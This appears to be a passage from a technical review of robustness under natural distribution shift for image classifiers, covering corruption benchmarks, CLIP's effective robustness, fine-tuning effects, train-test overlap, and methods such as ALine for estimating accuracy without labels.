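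On one video dataset, robustness to a synthetic change did carry over. Effective robustness to adversarial attacks had a correlation of 0.84 with effective robustness to small changes between frames. This fits the explanation, since both tests measure whether a network keeps its answer when the picture changes slightly. The adversarially trained models were 6.7 points above the line on average, but this was of limited use because those based on ResNet-50 were 8.5 points less accurate on the changed frames than the same network without adversarial training.

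### Natural shifts where augmentation helps

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) disputed the idea that synthetic training does not help with natural shifts. They introduced DeepAugment and tested it on several new collections of unmodified images, including ImageNet-Rendition (paintings, toys and other renditions), 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, and shopfronts from Google Street View. In the shopfront test, networks trained on pictures from North America had to recognise types of business in France.

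The table converts their error rates into accuracies, in percent, for a ResNet-50.

| Test images | Ordinary | AugMix | DeepAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, the 200 classes with renditions | 92.1 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Renditions | 36.1 | 41.1 | 42.2 |
| Blurry photographs | 41.3 | 45.6 | 45.8 |
| Shopfronts, North America | 72.8 | 73.4 | 69.5 |
| Shopfronts, France | 43.3 | 44.6 | 40.9 |

Combining the two methods raised accuracy to 46.8% on renditions and 48.3% on blurry photographs. Accuracy on renditions rose by 10.7 points but hardly changed on the matching ImageNet classes, so a general improvement in accuracy cannot explain the gain. Neither method helped much with the French shopfronts, and DeepAugment made the results worse. On a dataset of clothing photographs that varied in viewpoint, zoom and how much of the garment was hidden, the gains were small and mostly followed improvements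 on the original test.

The combined synthetic training method cut the error rate by 20 percentage points on artificially blurred images and by 7 on real blurry photographs. Part of the benefit carried over because both sets of images were blurred, but real blur varies more than artificial blur, and the photographs may also have been difficult for other reasons.

Renditions such as paintings and toys need a different explanation, because they are not corrupted photographs. ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture, which renditions often lack. Training on images with distorted textures may lead a network to use shape as well. ImageNetV2 photographs have normal textures, so using shape helps little there.

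Taori and colleagues later added the renditions and the DeepAugment models to their collection. They confirmed the large gains on the renditions, where two networks that combined DeepAugment with AugMix had effective robustness of 10.2 and 11.2 points, but found no such benefit on ImageNetV2. The correlation between robustness to corruptions and robustness to renditions was 0.35 across all non-standard models and 0.76 across models with non-adversarial robustness training.

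The two teams' results are therefore compatible. Basart and colleagues refute the broad claim that synthetic training never helps on natural images, and they conclude that robustness is not a single quantity. A result on ImageNet-C can help predict performance on renditions or blurry photographs and still be nearly useless for predicting an extra gain on a reproduced test set.

### Choosing better corruptions

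If some corruptions are more informative than others, a better selection might give better forecasts. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, looked for a better selection among 40 corruptions. They trained one network on each corruption and measured how well it resisted the others. They considered two corruptions to overlap if training on either one helped with the other. They then used a clustering method to sort the corruptions into six groups. Five roughly match blurs, lighting changes, spatial distortions, fine-grained damage and colour changes, and the sixth is a mixture.

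They then drew corruptions at random from these groups to build thousands of small benchmarks. For 21 varied models, they compared the loss of accuracy on each benchmark with the loss on five natural test sets. With six corruptions per benchmark, the average correlation rose from 0.668 when the corruptions came from two groups to 0.716 when they came from all six. With three corruptions from every group, it reached 0.748. The averages for ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, an older benchmark of slightly changing image sequences, were 0.702 and 0.650, but it is unclear which figure belongs to which benchmark.

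ImageNetV2 was the exception. The new benchmarks with three corruptions per group had a correlation of 0.785 with it, compared with 0.857 and 0.920 for the two older benchmarks. Laugros and colleagues could not explain why.

These figures look far more promising than the 0.25 of Taori and colleagues, but they measure something different. Laugros and colleagues used the raw loss of accuracy, without first removing the part that accuracy on the original test predicts. On ImageNetV2, the raw line gives a loss of

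original accuracy − (1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2) = 20.2 − 0.11 × original accuracy.

Based on the linear trend, a small ResNet-18 with 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet should lose 12.5 points on ImageNetV2, while a large network pretrained on Instagram photographs, with 84.2%, should lose 10.9. The larger network also loses less accuracy on corrupted images, an average of 21 points against 35 for the ResNet-18 in tests by Taori and colleagues. Across a mix of weak and strong models, the two losses can therefore be highly correlated even if resisting corruptions does not itself help on ImageNetV2.

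This could also explain why the newer selections of corruptions were worse predictors on ImageNetV2. Accuracy losses there depend almost entirely on original accuracy, so the best predictor may be the benchmark that follows original accuracy most closely. Covering more kinds of corruption would add information about other abilities, which helps predict performance on drawings or unusual viewpoints but is mostly noise for a reproduced test set. Repeating the comparison with effective robustness would test this.

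### When corruptions are no longer new

ImageNet-C was a fair test of how networks trained only on ImageNet handle unfamiliar corruptions. Many current models are trained on huge web collections that already contain blurred, noisy and badly compressed images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched one such collection, LAION-400M, and easily found images with corruptions like those in ImageNet-C. They argue that a high score on ImageNet-C may now reflect familiarity with these corruptions rather than an ability to handle new ones.

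The tested models had an average accuracy close to or above 60% on ImageNet-C, and it fell only slightly as the corruptions became more severe. These scores are well short of perfect, but they are levelling off, so the benchmark separates strong models less clearly than it used to.

Li and colleagues designed six stranger distortions to replace the old ones. One rebuilds the image as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and another covers it with stickers. The new images are about 70 from LAION on a standard measure of distance between image collections, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. Accuracy among nine web-trained models also varied much more on the new test, with a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with an average of about 10 on other common robustness tests.

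They also trained one large model on the new distortions to check that the damaged images were still recognisable. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on images with stickers and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, but fell from 99.8% to 99.2% on undamaged images. So even in a model that has learned from billions of images, training on a specific kind of damage can greatly improve accuracy on that damage without improving it on ordinary pictures.

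Web-trained models make it harder to forecast from corruption scores, which was already difficult because of the weak correlations found in 2020. Such a model may score well on ImageNet-C because it has seen similar images, so its distance above a line fitted to ImageNet-only models doesn't measure the same thing as it does for those models. Harder distortions avoid this problem for now, but they are no more common in reproduced test sets.

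### Whether one shifted test predicts another

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* examined the same problem in language models. The researchers fine-tuned models from the OPT and OLMo2 families to judge the logical relationship between two sentences, such as whether the second follows from the first. They trained on small samples from one dataset and repeatedly measured accuracy on that dataset and seven others during training.

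At each of these points, they calculated how far accuracy on each shifted dataset lay above or below the value predicted from ID accuracy, the same correction used to calculate effective robustness. The partial correlation between two shifted datasets is the correlation between these differences. It is positive if a model tends to do better than expected on both at the same points in training. Without this correction, two datasets could appear closely related only because the model was improving overall.

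The results showed no consistent pattern. The same two datasets could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative correlation for another, and larger models did not show stronger relationships. A model could also do well on one dataset and poorly on another. The largest OPT model, trained on one dataset, reached 86.0% on a second and 49.7% on a third, where guessing would give 50%.

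The study followed each model through training, whereas Taori and colleagues compared finished models with each other. Both found that the relationship between two shifted tests depends on which models are included, as the rise from 0.35 to 0.76 on renditions also shows. A correlation measured on one group of models is therefore weak evidence about a new model trained differently.

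## Pretrained and zero-shot models that leave the line

Corruption training leaves a model on the ImageNetV2 line, but learning from a different collection of images can put it above the line. This usually happens through pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large general dataset. Developers can then fine-tune the network by training it further on the task's own images, or skip this step and use it as a zero-shot model. On reproduced test sets, zero-shot models usually lose less accuracy than the trend line predicts, and fine-tuning removes most or all of this advantage. Researchers still refer to a zero-shot model's accuracy on the original test set as in-distribution (ID) accuracy, although the model never trained on images from that source.

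### ImageNet classifiers on the CIFAR-10 remakes

Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 without training them on it. ImageNet has more than 100 classes for dog breeds, while CIFAR-10 has a single dog class, so the researchers listed by hand the ImageNet classes that belong to each CIFAR-10 class. For each image, they took the highest-scoring of the listed classes and counted any dog breed as "dog".

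On both CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, these classifiers fall on a second line closer to the diagonal. This suggests that part of the usual accuracy drop comes from training on CIFAR-10 and the rest from harder images.

The same experiments included CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP learned to match 400 million web images with their text. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest match. The table shows where each kind of model lies.

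| Training | Position relative to the ordinary CIFAR-10 line |
|---|---|
| ImageNet only | Above, on a separate line |
| ImageNet pictures of the ten CIFAR-10 classes only | Above, but closer to the line |
| CLIP, zero-shot | Slightly above |
| CLIP, with a final layer trained on CIFAR-10 | Above, especially the stronger of two versions |
| ImageNet, then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 | On the line |
| CIFAR-10 plus unlabelled Tiny Images | On the line with one method; above it on CIFAR-10.1 and below it on CIFAR-10.2 with another |

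The models in the first three rows lie at different distances from the line, even though none was trained on CIFAR-10, apart from any copies in CLIP's web data. Leaving CIFAR-10 out of training therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the data used instead or the training method must also matter.

Extra data does not always move a model off the line, as the last row shows. CIFAR-10 and both remakes come from Tiny Images, so the unlabelled pictures may have included some of the new test images. Even so, one of the models lies exactly on the ordinary line. Miller and colleagues suggest that its developers may have lost the variety of Tiny Images by using a CIFAR-10 classifier to select the pictures.

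### What happens during fine-tuning

A zero-shot model lies above the line, but it loses this advantage during full fine-tuning and ends up on the line. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) tracked this loss in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* by testing models after every pass through the training images. Most of their models came from Big Transfer (BiT), a family of residual networks pretrained on ImageNet, on the larger ImageNet-21k or on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images.

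They fitted the ordinary trend line on the logit scale:

logit(new accuracy) = A · logit(original accuracy) + B.

For CIFAR-10.1, A is 0.832 and B is −0.474, with an R² of 0.998. For ImageNetV2, A is 0.923 and B is −0.490, with an R² of 0.996.

Effective robustness started near zero, rose to a peak and then faded as the model approached its final accuracy. Networks trained from random weights showed no significant effective robustness at any point. The pattern hardly depended on the learning rate or on whether the researchers trained the whole network or only its last layer.

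The advantage declined even though the model's accuracy rose on both tests, because the rise on the reproduction was too small to keep the model above the line. An advantage measured halfway through training therefore doesn't predict the finished model's advantage.

Andreassen and colleagues point out that the peak comes partly from how effective robustness is measured. A model that loses no accuracy on the new test lies on the diagonal, so its effective robustness equals the distance between the diagonal and the line. The table gives this distance at several accuracies, calculated from their two fits.

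| Original accuracy | Forecast for CIFAR-10.1 | Distance to the diagonal | Forecast for ImageNetV2 | Distance to the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23.5% | 6.5 points | 21.9% | 8.1 points |
| 50% | 38.4% | 11.6 points | 38.0% | 12.0 points |
| 70% | 55.8% | 14.2 points | 57.2% | 12.8 points |
| 80% | 66.4% | 13.6 points | 68.8% | 11.2 points |
| 90% | 79.5% | 10.5 points | 82.3% | 7.7 points |
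| 98% | 94.1% | 3.9 points | 95.7% | 2.3 points |

Even a model with no accuracy drop would therefore show effective robustness rising and then falling as it learned. When Andreassen and colleagues expressed effective robustness as a share of the distance from the line to the diagonal, the peak disappeared and the share mostly declined throughout fine-tuning. The final loss is still real, because the line and the diagonal are 11 points apart at 80% ImageNet accuracy and the fine-tuned models end up almost on the line.

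Pretraining on larger random samples of JFT raised the peak on CIFAR-10.1 until the sample reached 32 million images. The peak then levelled off, perhaps because every network had the same number of training steps. Adding a stage of ImageNet training between ImageNet-21k and CIFAR-10 lowered the peak by about one point. Fine-tuning on only the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 training images raised the peak, but these models ended with lower accuracy on the original test set.

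Andreassen and colleagues also tried to preserve the advantage. They considered whether the network loses it by forgetting what it learned in pretraining. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39% accuracy on ImageNet by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data kept its ImageNet accuracy at 63%, but didn't preserve any more of its effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1. Gradually removing the easy images from training didn't help either.

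Whether a model stays above the line after fine-tuning depends on the shifted test set. A large BiT model fine-tuned on ImageNet ended up on the ImageNetV2 line but stayed above the lines for ImageNet-Rendition and ObjectNet, a set of photographs with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints. The researchers could not explain the difference.

### Models that make different mistakes

Mania and Sra's theory of the trend line assumes that a weaker classifier is rarely right where a stronger one is wrong. Andreassen and colleagues found that this assumption fails for zero-shot CLIP and for a BiT model stopped at its peak. The theory's other assumption, which limits how much patterns of right and wrong answers can change between the two test sets, still held for both models.

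These models also correctly classified some images that every ordinary ImageNet classifier in the comparison got wrong. Such images made up 4.8% of the original test set. The BiT model got 10% of them right, or 237 images, and CLIP about 8%. The researchers looked through the 237 images and found no common feature. Guo later found that most images missed by every classifier have wrong labels, which may explain why neither model got more of them right.

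However, making different mistakes is not enough to put a model above the line. CLIP with a final layer trained on ImageNet had effective robustness close to zero, but its mistakes still differed from those of ordinary classifiers more than usual.

### CLIP on ImageNetV2

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, while the original CLIP models lose about six. The best zero-shot CLIP model scores 76.2% on ImageNet, so a six-point drop would leave it at about 70% on ImageNetV2. Andreassen and colleagues' line predicts 64.2%, which makes the model's effective robustness about six points, far more than any corruption training achieved without a large loss of accuracy.

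We can also measure CLIP's horizontal distance from the line. An ordinary classifier would need about 81% accuracy on ImageNet to match CLIP's 70.2% on ImageNetV2, so CLIP is five points to the left of the line as well as six points above it. Seen this way, CLIP is a good classifier that lacks the extra accuracy on the original test that comes from training on ImageNet.

The effect of adapting CLIP to ImageNet supports this. Radford and colleagues trained a simple classifier on CLIP's image features using the ImageNet training set, which raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points to 85.4%. At that accuracy, the line predicts 75.8% on ImageNetV2. Andreassen and colleagues found that the adapted model has no effective robustness, so adaptation probably raised its ImageNetV2 accuracy by five or six points, even though the model lost its six-point advantage over the line.

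The adapted model is the better choice for accuracy on ImageNetV2, but not on other shifts. Adaptation lowered accuracy by 4.7 points on renditions, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 2.8 on sketches, and slightly lowered the average over seven natural shifts. ImageNetV2 was the only one of the seven with a significant gain, probably because its makers followed ImageNet's original procedure so closely.

CLIP's robustness advantage fades gradually as it receives more labelled examples. A classifier adapted with only 16 ImageNet images per class is as accurate on ImageNet as the zero-shot one, but less robust on average across the seven shifts.

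Fine-tuning can look better when judged by raw accuracy. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven fine-tuning methods in six training domains. Full fine-tuning had the highest average OOD score, 73%, and training only a final layer had the lowest, 61%. These scores don't measure distance from a trend line, so they don't contradict the loss of effective robustness.

### Training data as the source of the advantage

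CLIP learns from far more images than ordinary classifiers do, and from different ones. It also learns from text, uses a different training objective and takes written prompts. Fang and colleagues tested separately whether each of these differences could explain why CLIP leaves the line.

The number of training images was the easiest explanation to rule out, because training on less of the same data only moves a model along the line.

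To isolate the effect of text, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They then trained some models on the images with this text, as CLIP does, and others on the same images with class labels. Both followed roughly the same trend. The best text-trained model scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 24.0% on ImageNetV2, compared with the 23.0% predicted by Andreassen and colleagues' line. Starting from CLIP's trained text component raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

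Their next experiment kept CLIP-like images and removed nearly all of the language. They used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training produces effective robustness. They first trained a network on the images alone, then searched the captions for ImageNet class names and used the matches as labels. These labels covered only 11% of the images. The resulting classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet, compared with 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on YFCC-15M, and had similar effective robustness.

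The wording of the prompts didn't explain the advantage either. More than a hundred variations changed CLIP's accuracy considerably, but any gain in effective robustness was no larger than the gain from mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses. Networks trained on ImageNet with objectives similar to CLIP's showed little or no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution is the main cause of the advantage, and their experiments support this well. Their claim that the advantage comes from more diverse data is harder to establish, because YFCC-15M also differs from ImageNet in its subjects, style and selection process, and the experiments don't separate the effects of these differences. Using more data from other sources doesn't guarantee an advantage either, since Taori and colleagues found that some models trained on much larger datasets showed no positive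 effective robustness.

### Adding a second reference test

If the training data are responsible, it may be unfair to compare a web-trained model with an ImageNet-trained one at equal ImageNet accuracy, because the ImageNet test matches only the second model's training data. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that using a test matched to the web-trained model's data instead can reverse the conclusion about which model is more robust.

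One study compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M. To make a test set that matched YFCC, it held out images whose tags named exactly one ImageNet class. When ImageNetV2 accuracy was plotted against ImageNet accuracy, the line for the YFCC models was mostly above the line for the ImageNet models. When it was plotted against YFCC test accuracy, the ImageNet models' line was mostly higher. Each group seemed more robust when the reference test came from the other group's training data.

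Shi and colleagues therefore use both reference tests. With x and y as a model's accuracies on them, they predict

logit(OOD accuracy) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b,

where w₁, w₂ and b come from a fit to all the models. The line becomes a plane, and effective robustness becomes the distance above it. To fit the plane, they trained models on each dataset alone and on mixtures of the two.

For ImageNet and YFCC models on ImageNetV2, the second test raised R² from 0.990 to 0.999 and cut the average error from 1.44 points to 0.54. The next table shows how much higher effective robustness was, on average, for models trained on other data than for those trained on the original data.

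| Shifted test | Models compared | Advantage with one reference test | Advantage with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | ImageNet over CIFAR-10 | 2.7 points | 1.5 points |
| CIFAR-10.2 | ImageNet over CIFAR-10 | 5.6 points | 1.3 points |
| ImageNetV2 | YFCC over ImageNet | 2.9 points | 0.0 points |
| ImageNetV2 | LAION over ImageNet | 2.6 points | −0.1 points |

The advantage disappears on ImageNetV2, but more than half of it remains on CIFAR-10.1. That remainder is hard to interpret because individual models within each group vary by about a point.

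A plane has one more adjustable number than a line, so it must match the models used in the fit at least as well. Models left out of the fit are a better test. Shi and colleagues downloaded OpenCLIP models, public versions of CLIP trained on 400 million LAION images. On ImageNetV2, these models were 4.7 points above the line with ImageNet as the only reference, and 0.4 points above the plane with both references. SLIP, which combines CLIP training with learning from images alone, went from 5.3 points above the line to 0.1 points below the plane.

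The correction worked less well on renditions, where it reduced the same OpenCLIP models' advantage from 39.8 points to 7.5. So the plane accounts for almost all of the departure from the line on a reproduced test set, but not on every natural shift.

The fine-tuning method WiSE-FT, which averages a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, also kept a little of the advantage. For LAION models fine-tuned on ImageNet, it gave 1.7 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2 with one reference and 0.8 with two, while ordinary fine-tuning gave −0.1 and 0.5. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this because the training distribution of an averaged model is unclear.

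They conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more effectively robust than standard classifiers. They and Fang and colleagues both attribute the departure from the line to training data, but they disagree on whether an advantage that comes from training data should count as robustness. Under either definition, anyone who uses the ordinary line to predict a zero-shot model's ImageNetV2 accuracy from its ImageNet accuracy alone will underestimate it by several points.

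The second reference test helps only when the models were trained on different data. When they were trained on the same data, the measures with one and two reference tests can rank them differently. For LAION models on ImageNetV2, the rank correlation between the two measures was −0.49, so Shi and colleagues don't recommend replacing the usual one-test measure for models that share training data.

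Their method also requires knowing what each model trained on, so it can't be applied directly to models with private training data, which include many of the strongest current vision-language models. The plane's success with OpenCLIP doesn't guarantee that any single line or plane will fit those models. A forecaster would need labelled results on ImageNetV2 from closely related models.

### Leaked and similar images

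A web-trained model might also do well on ImageNetV2 because its training data included the test images. This is plausible for CLIP because the ImageNetV2 photographs come from Flickr, and CLIP's training data include part of a large Flickr collection.

Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for near-copies of images from 35 test sets. The median overlap was 2.2%. Accuracy on each full test set rarely differed by more than 0.1 percentage points from accuracy on the images without a detected copy. The largest difference was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs with 12.1% overlap. Copies may have little effect on accuracy because the accompanying text often doesn't mention what the model is tested on. But the researchers could not check how many copies their detector missed among the 400 million training images, and the copied test images may have been easier or harder than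 the rest.

For leakage to explain the six-point advantage, about 17% of ImageNetV2 would have to be in CLIP's training data. This assumes that CLIP would otherwise score the 64.2% that the line predicts and that it gets every leaked image right, so each leaked image adds 0.358 correct answers on average. That much leakage is possible in principle but far above the typical overlap.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found near-copies of 2.67% of the original test images in ImageNet's own training data, compared with 0.14% in LAION-400M. These copies slightly raise the ImageNet scores of ordinary classifiers, which makes zero-shot models look more robust by comparison. If a classifier with 76% accuracy gets all of the copied images right, removing them from the test set would lower its score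 by less than 0.7 points.

Training images can also help if they resemble the test images without being copies. A CLIP model's accuracy was 35% on sketches with no close match in its training data and up to 69% on those with a duplicate. To measure the effect of such matches, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed every LAION image that was closer to a test image than any ImageNet training image was, and retrained CLIP. Accuracy fell on some test sets but remained high overall, so close matches can't be the main reason for CLIP's performance on unfamiliar images.

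*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) takes the opposing view that similar training images help CLIP on natural shifts. It bases this on an overlap analysis in which accuracy fell on ImageNetV2 but rose on artificially restyled ImageNet images. The analysis covers only a small part of CLIP's training data, so it can't show how much of the full model's advantage comes from overlap.

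Newer models need their own checks for overlap between training data and test set, because ImageNetV2 has been public since 2019 and later web collections could contain its test files. Low overlap in the data behind CLIP or LAION-400M doesn't show how much these later collections overlap.

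## Predicting accuracy on a reproduced test set without labels

A trend line predicts most models' accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 or ImageNetV2 well, but fitting the line requires labelled images from the new test set. Several methods estimate accuracy from unlabelled images alone. The best are off by one or two percentage points on average on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2. On CIFAR-10.2, nearly all the methods are off by about four points or more, although the models' true accuracies there follow an equally straight line.

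### Agreement in place of accuracy

Baek and colleagues use agreement, the share of images on which two models give the same answer, right or wrong. They plotted agreement on the shifted test set against agreement on the original one for many pairs of neural networks. Whenever accuracies closely followed a line on the probit scale, agreements followed a line with nearly the same slope and offset. Agreements were scattered when accuracies were.

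This gives a simple forecasting method, which they call ALine-S:

1. Run a collection of networks on the original test images and on the new, unlabelled ones.
2. Calculate the agreement of every pair of networks on each set. Fifty networks give 1,225 pairs.
3. Convert the agreements to probits and fit a straight line through them.
4. Use this line to convert each network's accuracy on the original test into a forecast for the new one.

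Only the last step uses labels, and they are the original test's labels.

It isn't obvious why the two lines match, because the agreement of two networks differs from the accuracy of either, and the lines match even for pairs of inaccurate networks. They match only for neural networks. On CIFAR-10 images with fog, random forests and nearest-neighbour methods follow the same accuracy line as the networks but have different agreement lines.

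The table gives the fitted lines for the three reproductions and two corruptions. For the last column, Baek and colleagues drew 1,000 random groups of ten models and subtracted the agreement slope from the accuracy slope in each group.

| Shifted test set | Slope: accuracy, agreement | Offset: accuracy, agreement | R²: accuracy, agreement | 95% interval for the difference in slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
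| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842, 0.857 | −0.216, −0.205 | 0.999, 0.997 | −0.046 to 0.017 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, 0.839 | −0.287, −0.226 | 0.999, 0.996 | −0.120 to −0.030 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946, 0.972 | −0.309, −0.274 | 0.997, 0.993 | −0.072 to 0.061 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834, 0.870 | −0.228, −0.239 | 0.995, 0.996 | −0.077 to 0.053 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.762, 0.766 | −0.289, −0.266 | 0.974, 0.974 | −0.067 to 0.047 |

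CIFAR-10.2 is the only one of the five whose interval excludes zero.

### A forecast at 95% accuracy

Suppose a network scores 95% on CIFAR-10, or 1.645 in probits. For CIFAR-10.2, the agreement line gives 0.839 × 1.645 − 0.226 = 1.154, or 87.6% accuracy. The accuracy line, which a forecaster couldn't fit without labels, gives 0.768 × 1.645 − 0.287 = 0.976, or 83.6%. The next table repeats this calculation for the other CIFAR-10 shifts.

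| Shifted test set | Forecast from the agreement line | Forecast from the accuracy line |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 88.6% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 87.6% | 83.6% |
| Fog | 88.3% | 87.4% |
| Snow | 84.0% | 83.3% |

The label-free forecast is four points too high on CIFAR-10.2 and within about one point on the other test sets. For a network with 80% accuracy on ImageNet, the agreement line predicts 70.7% on ImageNetV2 and the accuracy line predicts 68.7%. The two slopes don't differ significantly, but the agreement line's slightly higher slope and its higher offset together add two points.

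These calculations match the measured errors. ALine-S was off by an average of 1.17 points on CIFAR-10.1, 2.08 on ImageNetV2 and 3.93 on CIFAR-10.2. Baek and colleagues write in their introduction that the error is at most 2% wherever agreement follows a line, but their results for CIFAR-10.2 contradict this.

They also recommend checking that the agreement line is straight before trusting a forecast. This check catches some bad forecasts. The agreement R² was 0.226 on the tissue slides from a new hospital and 0.424 on photographs from new wildlife cameras, where the forecasts were off by eight and six points respectively. On CIFAR-10.2, however, the agreement R² was 0.996, so the check would have given no warning. A straight agreement line is good evidence that the accuracies also follow a line, but that line can differ from the agreement line.

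### Adding each network's own agreements

ALine-S gives the same forecast to any two networks with the same original accuracy. A second version, ALine-D, also uses how often each network agrees with the others on the new images. For two networks h and h′, it sets the average of their unknown new accuracies, in probits, equal to

Φ⁻¹(new agreement) + a · (average Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(original agreement)),

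where a is the slope of the agreement line. The bracket measures how far the pair's accuracy exceeds its agreement on the original test, and a rescales this difference for the new test.

For example, suppose two networks each score 95% on CIFAR-10 and agree on 94% of its images. The agreement line for CIFAR-10.1 predicts that they will agree on 87% of the new images. If they do, the formula gives 1.126 + 0.857 × (1.645 − 1.555) = 1.203, which corresponds to an average accuracy of 88.6%, the same forecast as ALine-S. If they agree on only 85%, the formula's forecast falls to 86.7%.

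One pair of networks gives only the average of their two accuracies. Three networks give three equations with three unknowns, enough to find each accuracy. If the averages for the pairs AB, AC and BC are 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 probits, then A is at 1.0, B at 1.2 and C at 1.4, or 84%, 88% and 92%. With more networks there are more equations than unknowns, so ALine-D takes the least-squares solution.

On the tissue slides, this cut the average error from 8.3 points to 5.5. On the three reproductions, it reduced the error by at most 0.06 points, because the networks lie so close to the line that there is little to correct individually. The error on CIFAR-10.2 comes from the gap between the agreement and accuracy lines, which affects all the networks.

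Both versions need a collection of networks, but these can be snapshots from a single training run. Baek and colleagues saved a ResNet-18's predictions every five passes through the CIFAR-10 training data and a ResNet-50's after every pass through ImageNet. ALine-D then predicted accuracy with an average error of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNetV2. These errors are larger than with independently trained networks, but a single training run takes much less computation.

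### Borrowing a line from a corruption

A forecaster could also corrupt the original test images, fit an accuracy line to the results and use that line to predict accuracy on the reproduced test set. This method needs no new labels either.

For the network with 95% accuracy, the fog line gives 87.4% and the snow line 83.3%. The fog prediction is only half a point too low for CIFAR-10.1 but 3.8 points too high for CIFAR-10.2. The snow prediction is within 0.3 points for CIFAR-10.2 but 4.6 points too low for CIFAR-10.1. Nothing about the two remakes suggests that one should resemble fog and the other snow, so the close matches are probably coincidences.

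Comparing agreement lines wouldn't have helped a forecaster choose the right corruption. At 95% accuracy, the agreement lines of both remakes are within a point of fog's and more than three points above snow's. The forecaster would have chosen fog and made almost the same mistake on CIFAR-10.2 as one who used ALine-S.

### Learning from many altered test sets

A forecaster can create many altered test sets instead of relying on one corruption, and learn how accuracy falls as the sets become less like the training data. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, did this for one classifier at a time. They replaced the backgrounds of labelled images with pieces of other photographs and applied random combinations of changes such as rotation, brightness and colour. This gave them 3,000 labelled sets of handwritten digits and 1,600 of everyday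 objects.

They measured the difference between each altered set and the training data with the Fréchet distance,

‖μ − μ′‖² + Tr(Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^½),

where μ and μ′ are the average features that the classifier extracts from the two sets, Σ and Σ′ are the covariances of those features, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Across the altered sets, accuracy fell steadily as this distance grew, with a rank correlation of about −0.91. They then used the relationship to forecast accuracy on real test sets. The table compares their linear forecasts with a simpler estimate, the share of images on which the classifier's confidence exceeds 0.7. Confidence here means the probability that the classifier assigns to its chosen class.

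| Real test set | True accuracy | Forecast from the distance | Share above 0.7 confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.5% | 26.3% | 10.1% |
| USPS (handwritten digits) | 64.1% | 50.1% | 43.6% |
| Pascal (objects) | 86.1% | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| Caltech (objects) | 93.4% | 79.8% | 93.3% |

Forecasts based on the distance were much better for the digits, but still 14 points too low on USPS. They were also 14 points too low on Caltech, where the simpler estimate was almost exact. None of these test sets is a reproduction, so the errors don't apply directly to CIFAR-10.1 or ImageNetV2.

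In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) fitted regressions to ImageNet-C and applied them to four natural shifts: ImageNetV2, renditions, sketches and video frames. They kept similar shifts together so that none of the test shifts closely resembled those used for fitting, which would have given the regressions an unfair advantage. Most of the measures they tried, including the Fréchet distance, were informative about unfamiliar corruptions but failed on the natural shifts, where they did worse than simply taking a network's average confidence as its predicted accuracy.

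Distances between datasets are a poor guide to accuracy on reproduced test sets in particular. CIFAR-10.1 is very hard to tell apart from CIFAR-10, yet classifiers do clearly worse on it. A regression that links large accuracy drops to large visible differences would probably predict almost no drop on CIFAR-10.1.

The same weakness appears in other natural shifts. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*, compared several scores for predicting accuracy. The Fréchet distance had an average R² of 0.874 with accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images but only 0.071 on Office-31, a set of pictures of office objects from three sources. The Office-31 figure is uncertain because three sources give only six combinations of training and test data. Their own score, based on how much one training step on the new images would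 change the network's last layer, also did worse on Office-31, with an R² of 0.608 compared with 0.970 on corrupted CIFAR-10.

Corrupted images can still be useful for calibration if the score is good. *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (Deng, Suh and colleagues, 2023) combines a network's confidence with how evenly its predictions are spread over the classes. The score is the nuclear norm, or sum of singular values, of a table of predicted probabilities with one row per image. After scaling, it is 1 if the network is certain about every image and predicts each class equally often. With ten classes, it drops to 0.32 if the network predicts the same class with certainty for every image, and to 0.1 if it always gives every class the same probability.

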